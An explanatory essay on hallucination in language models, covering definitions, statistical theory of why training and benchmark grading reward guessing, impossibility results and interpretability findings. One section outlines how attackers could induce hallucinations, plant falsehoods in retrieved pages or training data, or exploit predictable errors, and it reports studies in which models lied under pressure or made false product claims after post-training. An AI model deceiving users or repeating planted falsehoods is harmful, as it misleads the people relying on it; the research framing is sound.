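# Hallucination in large language models, and how adversaries could induce it

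## What a hallucination is, and what it means to induce one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is accurate, but some is false, and the false parts read as fluently and confidently as the rest, sometimes with a precise date or a reference. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Developers do not intend them and work to reduce them. Other people may want to cause more of them, or to pass off their own falsehoods as a model's answer, and distinguishing these cases takes some care.

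### How a language model produces text

The program works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Because of that randomness, the same question can get different answers. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned during training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has about 600 billion.

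Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts an enormous body of text well. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, so the model learns to write fluently and picks up facts along the way. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights again so that the model answers questions usefully and safely instead of merely continuing a document. Both stages contribute to hallucination, because some facts follow no pattern that pretraining could capture, and the usual tests reward guessing over saying "I don't know".

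After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the context changes from one conversation to the next. The context is all the text the model is given, including the question, the earlier exchanges, and any instructions from the company running the service. Many products add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches web pages or files and puts them into the context. A false answer can therefore start in the weights or in the context, and anyone who wants to change what a model says has to alter one or the other.

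### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a different title and year, all wrong.

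Usage is looser than this suggests. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a survey of how researchers define the term, lists meanings ranging from "unpredictable outputs" to fictitious references attributed to real authors. Part of the reason is that the meaning has changed over time, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The word first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it happened to be true. With chatbots, which often have no source document, it came to cover fluent falsehoods about the world in general.

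The main division today is between extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, gives the example of a user who asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, and a model that describes the store's unique collection of novels. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts, or finds no support in, the text the model was given. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model summarizes a news article about a company whose revenue missed analysts' expectations, but writes that the company exceeded them. Intrinsic hallucinations are usually easier to check because the source text is available.

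Oddly, an intrinsic hallucination can be true. Suppose the context gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) classes this as an intrinsic hallucination, although 1998 is correct. Whether the user would call it a fault depends on what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should call anything a hallucination before settling three matters: which reference $W$ counts as the truth, which part of it the model can see, and which source wins when sources conflict (the policy $P$). Each claim $c$ in an answer to question $x$ then comes out true, false or unknown, and the answer is a hallucination if for at least one claim

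$$T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

This looks like bookkeeping. It starts to matter a good deal once an attacker writes one of the sources.

### Stale facts, lies and slips

Most careful accounts do not count every false answer as a hallucination. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since held the Games. Bang and colleagues call this a failure of factuality because the answer is wrong but accurately reflects what the model learned.

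A lie is different again, because a liar believes something other than what he says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it either way. The researchers then put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement, and count a lie when its statement contradicts that belief. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from about 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The scenario supplies the intent to mislead, and the researchers did not check for it separately, so "lie" here means a statement that contradicts the model's belief under pressure. Still, the results distinguish accuracy from honesty, which people often confuse. Models trained with more computing power held more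 accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

Reasoning errors are harder to separate from hallucinations. A model can have every fact it needs and still reach the wrong conclusion. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, which they count as an intrinsic hallucination. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, prefer to put systematic reasoning failures in a separate category. They focus on answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answers change with irrelevant details. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions.

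The distinction is useful in practice because working step by step can fix the spelling error but can't produce a birthday the model never learned. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, goes through the word letter by letter and gets the count right.

### The dispute over the word

Many people dislike the term "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no senses. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) proposes "confabulation" instead, the psychiatric word for producing a false memory with no intent to deceive. The US standards agency NIST adopted that word in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". A footnote mentions the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics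 to software.

"Confabulation" is partly open to the same complaint, since doctors use it for patients with dementia or brain injuries. Its meaning also varies. NIST applies it to all confident falsehoods, including answers that contradict the prompt, while Farquhar and colleagues use it only for arbitrary ones.

Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", in the sense that Harry Frankfurt gave the word: speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. On their view a language model does not misperceive the world, because its makers built it to produce convincing text and not to represent anything. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this into something measurable. They take the probability $p$ that a model assigns to a statement being true, and compare it with $y$, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their index is

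$$BI = 1 - |r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Near 0, what the model asserts follows what it internally rates as likely (or systematically reverses it, as a liar's statements would). Near 1, the two have little to do with each other. A hallucination with a low index is an honest mistake, and one with a high index is bullshit.

Experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest that the label fits some models better than others. They simulated a shop in which an assistant advises customers. When the small model Llama-3-8b had no information about whether a product had the desired feature, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before post-training aimed at customer satisfaction, and in 84.5% afterwards. Its internal estimates of the truth deteriorated much less than its reporting of them. This counts against the idea that indifference to truth is inherent to language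 models, since training can evidently increase it a great deal and so can presumably reduce it too.

Still, "hallucination" is the commonly used word, and Liu and colleagues are probably right that a campaign to replace it would fail.

### Inducing, planting and waiting

Suppose someone wants an official to read a false statement in a chatbot's answer. There are broadly three ways to go about it.

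One is to make the model more likely to invent something. A question that assumes something false can do this, as the question about the Hong Kong bookstore did, though whoever asked it meant no harm. The result is an induced hallucination, in which the model itself produces the false content because someone arranged for it to err.

The attacker can also write false content for the model to repeat, and put it on a web page that a retrieval system fetches or in text that developers later use for training.

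An attacker can also exploit a model's errors without tampering with the model, its training or its sources, because some of the errors models make on their own are predictable. For example, if a chatbot keeps directing people to a web address that does not exist, anyone can register the address and wait for visitors.

In each case the official sees a confident, false sentence, but researchers would disagree about whether each one is a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which includes a planted claim that a model repeats. Bang and colleagues compare the answer with the material the model had access to, and they exclude any statement that some part of the training data supports. By that standard, a model that learned an attacker's fiction in training and repeats it has not hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues mention this definition and note that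 their analysis works for both, because they assume the training data contains no falsehoods. That assumption fails when an attacker plants false material in the training data.

The disagreement becomes stranger with retrieval. In another example from Bang and colleagues, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which Bang and colleagues score as an intrinsic hallucination. That score is fair given the question. But if an attacker wrote the document, the same scoring would count a model that repeats the attacker's claim as faithful, and one that ignores the document and gives the true answer as hallucinating. A developer who trained only for a good score on such a test would make the attacker's work easier.

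Some defences against ordinary hallucinations may not work against induced ones. The detection method of Farquhar and colleagues involves asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the meaning of its answers varies. They state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data. A planted falsehood may well produce the same wrong answer every time too. Teaching a model to abstain when uncertain has a similar limit, since a model given a clear but false source may show no uncertainty.

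### Chance failures and chosen failures

Published hallucination rates are averages. Users can estimate from them how often to expect a wrong answer if their questions resemble those in the test, which is what they need to know to judge safety in ordinary use. Judging security requires knowing whether someone who wants a wrong answer can get one, and a low average does not rule that out.

The reason is visible in the way Kalai and colleagues write the error rate:

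$$\text{err} = \sum_{(c,r)\in E} \mu(c)\,\hat p(r \mid c).$$

Here $\mu(c)$ is the probability that question $c$ comes up, $\hat p(r \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives response $r$ to it, and the sum runs over the set $E$ of wrong responses. The sum depends on $\mu$, which describes the ordinary mix of questions. An attacker instead picks the question, and often the moment and the particular error as well.

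Imagine a model that answers 1 question in 100 incorrectly. An attacker with access to the same model can privately ask it 10,000 questions and expect about 100 wrong answers. Whether these help the attacker depends on how the errors are distributed, which the average error rate doesn't show. If the model always fails on the same 1% of questions and never on the others, the attacker has a list of reliable failures and only needs to get the official to ask one of them. If the model instead has a 1% chance of failing on every question, the private search is useless, because the official would have to ask about 69 times before an error became more likely than not. The attacker would then do better to create the error, for instance by planting a document relevant to the question the official is sure to ask.

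Almost any model will answer some question wrongly, but that doesn't make averages worthless or every model defenceless. The official may never ask that question, and the wrong answer may not help the attacker or may be too absurd for anyone to believe. The danger depends on how much effort it takes to induce an error that is useful to the attacker, and on who the attacker is. Studies of attacks therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended result. This rate can only be interpreted alongside a description of the attacker.

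That description, called the threat model, covers what the attacker wants, what he can change and what he knows. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts attacks on predictive systems along these lines, and the scheme also applies to language models. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, extract private information from it, or make it produce output he has chosen. NIST calls the last goal an integrity violation, which includes deliberately causing false answers. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's weights, its source code or the material it receives in use, or he may only be able to send it questions.

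An attacker can have one of three levels of knowledge about a model. With white-box access, an attacker sees the model's internals, including its weights. Everyone has this access to a model that anyone can download. With black-box access, an attacker sees only the model's answers, as an ordinary chatbot user does. Grey-box access lies in between. NIST uses the term for a range of partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights. In a narrower sense, it means seeing the probabilities behind an answer but no other internals. White-box attacks assume extensive access, and researchers study them mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

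An attacker can control some of a model's input while knowing nothing about the model, for example by editing a public web page that the model later processes.

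## How training leads models to state falsehoods

A language model will invent a person's birthday even when no one is attacking it. In a September 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace this to the way developers train and test models. They argue that pretraining would produce some false statements even if every sentence in the training data were true, because a model that imitates text well must sometimes guess. Post-training leaves much of the guessing in place because developers judge models by tests that give points for correct guesses but none for "I don't know". The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April, keeps the argument and adds an experiment on four leading models.

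### Writing a true sentence and recognizing one

Recognizing a true sentence seems easier than producing one, and Kalai and colleagues express this intuition as an inequality. They divide all plausible texts into valid texts and errors, and imagine a yes/no test called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to decide whether each text is valid. Half the texts are valid ones, sampled in proportion to their frequency in the training data, and the rest are errors picked at random.

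Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above a threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors), the text gets the label "valid", and otherwise it gets the label "error". A model that does badly at labelling must also write many errors:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta.$$

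Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model's output is an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it mislabels. For a question $c$, $V_c$ is the set of valid responses and $E_c$ is the set of plausible wrong ones. Vertical bars give the size of a set, so the fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of plausible wrong ones. It is tiny when wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

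Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and assigns equal probability to each of 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, slightly below the threshold, so the model labels every date an error. That label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. Leaving aside "I don't know" as a possible response, and with $\delta$ at zero, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

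The proof treats errors rated too high and valid texts rated too low as separate cases. If the model gives an error more probability than the threshold, it will write that error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. If it gives valid texts too little probability, the missing probability goes mostly to errors. A calibrated model gives its low-rated texts about the same total probability as the training data do, and the valid texts among them can account for only a little of that total because each one is below the threshold.

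### Why pretrained models tend to be calibrated

Everything depends on $\delta$ being small. Let $A$ be the set of responses that the model rates above the threshold. Then

$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|,$$

where $\hat p(A)$ is the total probability the model gives to those responses and $p(A)$ is their share of the training data. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A small $\delta$ asks for much less than that, because it checks only one threshold. Even the ignorant model with its 365 equal dates passes.

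Pretraining pushes $\delta$ down because it minimizes the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training texts, so it is low when the model gives those texts high probability. Kalai and colleagues show that if we multiply the probability of everything in $A$ by a factor $s$ and then rescale so that the total is still 1, the slope of the loss at $s=1$ has exactly the size $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slight change in $s$ would therefore lower the loss. So $\delta$ should be small after training, assuming that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment and that training has roughly reached a minimum.

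As evidence, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterward. The graphs are suggestive but indirect evidence. The paper's predecessor, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), includes the same graphs and notes that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the generative calibration its theory concerns.

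A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The inequality permits this because the model is badly miscalibrated. If 90% of the training texts about birthdays give a date, its $\delta$ is 0.9. A model can therefore avoid the errors a calibrated model would make, but only by diverging from its training text, which pretraining penalizes.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can learn to recognize misspellings it has never seen because spelling follows rules, but no rule would let it work out a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues describe such cases with a mathematical model of "arbitrary facts". Each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a list of candidates, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with another. The training text gives the right answer to question $c$ with some fixed probability and otherwise gives the response "I don't know".

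How often a model will have to guess depends on how many of these facts the training data omit. Alan Turing found a way to estimate that, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next item drawn will be new, which statisticians call the missing mass, is roughly the share of items in the sample that occurred exactly once. This works because an item removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next one drawn, and it is new to the remaining items only if it occurred once.

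The singleton rate applies this to facts. It is

$$\text{sr} = \frac{|S|}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $S$ is the set of questions that the examples answer exactly once, not counting "I don't know" as an answer. The denominator counts examples and not people. If 100 examples give Einstein's birthday 80 times and the birthdays of 20 obscure people once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people are singletons.

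Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper then states that for any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99% over the random facts and the random training sample,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with $\sqrt N$ allows for an unrepresentative sample.

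Kalai and colleagues simplify this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full bound is lower. With 364 wrong dates, the fraction subtracts about 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million training examples, the sampling term subtracts another 1.5, leaving a bound of about 18% minus $\delta$. With 1 million examples, the sampling term grows to 11.8 points and the bound falls to about 8% minus $\delta$. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The 20% is an example, not a measurement of any real training set.

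For large samples, though, the bound is close to the best possible. The same theorem describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20.1% in the example with 100 million samples. This model memorizes every date in its training data. For anyone else, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks a date at random.

Kalai and colleagues do not expect a cleaner training set with plenty of "I don't know"s to cure hallucination. People who write "I don't know" are reporting gaps in their own knowledge. A model that imitates them learns how often to abstain, but the gaps in its own knowledge are different.

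Kalai and Vempala had reached a similar bound in a setup without questions or abstentions. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes sentences of this sort at random will write almost nothing but false ones, even if each word is a sensible prediction. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, separates two consequences of their result: a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate once the missing mass exceeds a small error term, and its hallucination rate is then roughly equal to the missing mass.

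Kalai and Vempala offer reasons to think that a fair number of facts appear only once, even on something as large as the web. Developers deliberately remove duplicates from training data, public meeting notes are full of details that nobody repeats, and in many kinds of data the share of facts that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. This makes a minor official a better subject for an adversary's misleading question than a president.

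### A test on film facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. They trained the models on sets of 10,000 film facts from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often facts repeated to control the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in roughly a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose more slowly than the share of one-off facts, which is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also increased.

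Deliberately making models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without loss of accuracy. When modern language models were fine-tuned on short biographies in this way, hallucination fell significantly in 6 of 8 configurations. If this holds at full scale, the widespread practice of removing every duplicate from training data makes hallucination worse.

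These results support the direction the theory predicts more than its exact numbers. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied with the type of model and the data, and they stopped trying to fit them. The journal lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. Those initials and employers match Kalai and Vempala, so they probably reviewed a test that supported their own theory.

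### Errors that missing facts can't explain

Invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine for submitting court cases that did not exist. But the singleton rate does not explain invented references well. Most publications are listed on web pages, on CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, so their titles should appear in the training data many times, and the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear so often. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

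"Poor model" has a precise meaning here. Let $\mathcal G$ be all the yes/no classifiers that one can build from a given family of models by setting a threshold, and let $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ be the lowest error rate that any of them achieves on the Is-It-Valid test. For multiple-choice questions with $C$ options and one right answer,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal G).$$

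The example is a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence beginning with "He", it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" using only the words "out of". No trigram model can do better than chance on the pair, so $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is 1/2, and with two options the error rate is at least 1/2 regardless of the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3's trouble with counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a milder case. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters harder to count.

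Models also fail on questions unlike those they trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in the training data and that some models may get wrong. An outsider can exploit this weakness. Kalai and Vempala's example is a prompt that begins to list the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", which has no truthful continuation except a retraction, and ordinary text seldom contains retractions.

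False training data are the most obvious cause. The theorems don't account for them, so real error rates should be higher than the bounds. Base models repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories from their training data, and post-training removes some of these. It is less likely to remove a falsehood nobody has noticed, such as one an attacker planted. Some questions also have answers that are too hard to compute, such as what an encrypted message says, although "I don't know" is a valid answer there too.

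Kalai and Vempala argue that intrinsic hallucinations are not statistically necessary, since a developer could in principle discard every answer that doesn't match the source text.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could largely correct this by teaching models to abstain when unsure, but Kalai and colleagues think that the way tests are graded works against it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $q$ is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right one time in 365, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Models with web search also gain by guessing when the search finds nothing.

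"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Even there, an abstention may get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect by testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the questions once unchanged and once with an added instruction to always make a best guess, because wrong answers carried no penalty.

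| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini got more questions right than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43% of the time, against 21% for o4-mini. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. It scored lower on the ordinary test because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

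This shows that the incentive exists, but it is harder to say whether it is the main reason hallucinations persist. Developers publish scores on these benchmarks when they release models, so they presumably care about them. But Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from grading, and GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions, which is evidence that a developer can accept a lower score and train a model to abstain.

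Rewards other than benchmark scores may do as much damage. Liang and colleagues simulated a shop and found that post-training for customer satisfaction multiplied false claims about products. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adopts the argument about grading and adds that AI graders tend to favour long answers and often miss subtle errors. If so, bluffing can score better than the formula suggests, because a fluent wrong answer sometimes earns a point.

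### Stating the price of a mistake

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize wrong answers and to tell the model how much. Say a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. With confidence $q$, answering earns on average

$$q - (1-q)L,$$

which is above zero exactly when $q > L/(1+L)$. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a target $t$, set $L/(1+L)=t$ and solve for the penalty:

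$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a target of 75% a penalty of 3, and a target of 90% a penalty of 9. A model that is 60% sure should answer under the first of those penalties, gaining 0.2 points on average, and abstain under the other two. (The 2025 text has two slips here. It gives the penalty for 75% as 2, and one sentence has the model abstain when its confidence is above the target instead of below it. The *Nature* version gets both right.)

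India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty, and that well-known benchmarks should adopt it, since specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards. A hidden penalty makes the ranking arbitrary, because a cautious model wins if the penalty happens to be high and a bold one wins if it happens to be low. When the penalty is stated, a single model can be the best at every setting by guessing when the penalty is low and abstaining when it is high.

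For the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. On the ordinary SimpleQA test, the method cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the test stated a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the method raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

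It also raised scores when the stated penalty was zero, but that comparison is weaker evidence because it used a different method. Abstaining has no benefit when mistakes carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

The experiment tests whether a different scoring rule would reward a developer for adopting a known fix. It didn't train any models under that rule, so it can't show how much hallucination would fall if every developer did. It does show that it isn't enough to tell current models the penalty. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the fix, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

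Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people hardly ever attach a confidence threshold to a question. The harm from an error varies with the subject, from the nuisance of a made-up acronym expansion to a made-up elevator capacity limit that could get someone killed. Even a model that followed stated thresholds perfectly would have to judge how harmful an error could be when a question came without one.

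### Is hallucination inevitable?

The result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that it is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of very limited use. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) show a related tradeoff for models that go beyond their training data. For broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

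Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much stronger claim that no language model, whatever its design or training, can be free of hallucination. Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonalization technique. They number all the models in some collection, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every model wrong about at least one question. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they define the right answer to each question so that it differs from the outputs of all the models up to that number. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

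The proof is sound, but few users would share its definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question and count any other as a hallucination. A model that says "I don't know" therefore hallucinates, unless that is the one correct output. By this standard, the program with the database and the calculator hallucinates on almost every question. So the two papers don't really contradict each other. Xu and colleagues prove that no model can get everything right. Kalai and colleagues agree that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but they deny that a model has to make something up when it doesn't know.

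The "truth" in the proof is an artificial function designed to make the models in the list fail. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so the result carries over. That establishes that there are questions models cannot answer correctly, but not that anyone will ask them.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) address this weakness in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove a slightly stronger version of the impossibility theorem, but also prove that the probability of hallucinating can be made as close to zero as one likes, given suitable algorithms and enough good training data. Both results can hold because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask the first question on an endless list half of the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model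 that gets only the first 20 right fails on infinitely many questions, but its users would see a failure less than once in a million questions.

Other impossibility arguments draw on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's halting problem. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these arguments before offering its own theorem. Suzuki and colleagues argue that unprovable statements don't force a model into error. For example, the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle whether the continuum hypothesis is true, and a model asked about it can correctly say so.

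However, the result is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests, because "enough" training data may be an enormous amount. The theorem assumes nothing about how the truth is structured, so a model may be unable to infer an answer from similar cases. In the worst case, it is reliable only on questions the training data already cover. The probability of error then depends on how much the data leave out, which is again Turing's missing mass. The guarantee also holds only when questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training, so it doesn't cover questions that an attacker picks.

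## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

Statistics can explain why a model must sometimes guess, but not why it declines to answer a question about one name and makes up facts about another. Interpretability researchers look for the reason in the calculation that turns a question into an answer.

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the small model Qwen3-4B. Between layers the token exists as a long list of numbers called activations, and each layer adds something to the list. Attention heads copy in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward networks seem to store many of the facts. A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers that shows up strongly in the activations when the concept is relevant. Researchers can test what a direction does by adding it to the activations $x$ while the model runs:

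$$x' = x + \alpha d.$$

Here $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add; a negative $\alpha$ subtracts it. If the answers change, the direction affects the model's behaviour and isn't just a by-product. This technique, called steering, requires white-box access.

### Recognizing a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) tested small Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. In all four categories, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name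 direction, while "Michael Joordan" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", activated an unknown-name direction.

Strengthening the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

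The unknown-name direction also makes later attention heads, which normally retrieve facts about the name, attend to it less. It therefore interferes with recall as well as making refusal more likely. Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, so post-training apparently connected refusal to an existing representation of whether a name is known.

### From a familiar name to a false title

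Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a way to trace such steps in more detail. They replace a model's feed-forward networks with a more interpretable substitute and map which of the substitute's features, or internal patterns, contribute to each output token. In a companion study, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they asked the assistant the same thing as a question, it apologized and said it had no record of him. The format of a conversation with the assistant was enough to activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declined by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened that group. The model could answer a question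 about Michael Jordan because features for known names and known answers suppressed the group. When the researchers increased the activity of the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

The same mechanism can produce a false answer without interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the known-name features, though more weakly than Jordan's. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model gave a title. It associated Karpathy with deep learning, which made that paper a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined the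 same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but hallucinated when they turned those features up.

The model recognized Karpathy's name but didn't know the answer. This may help explain invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly.

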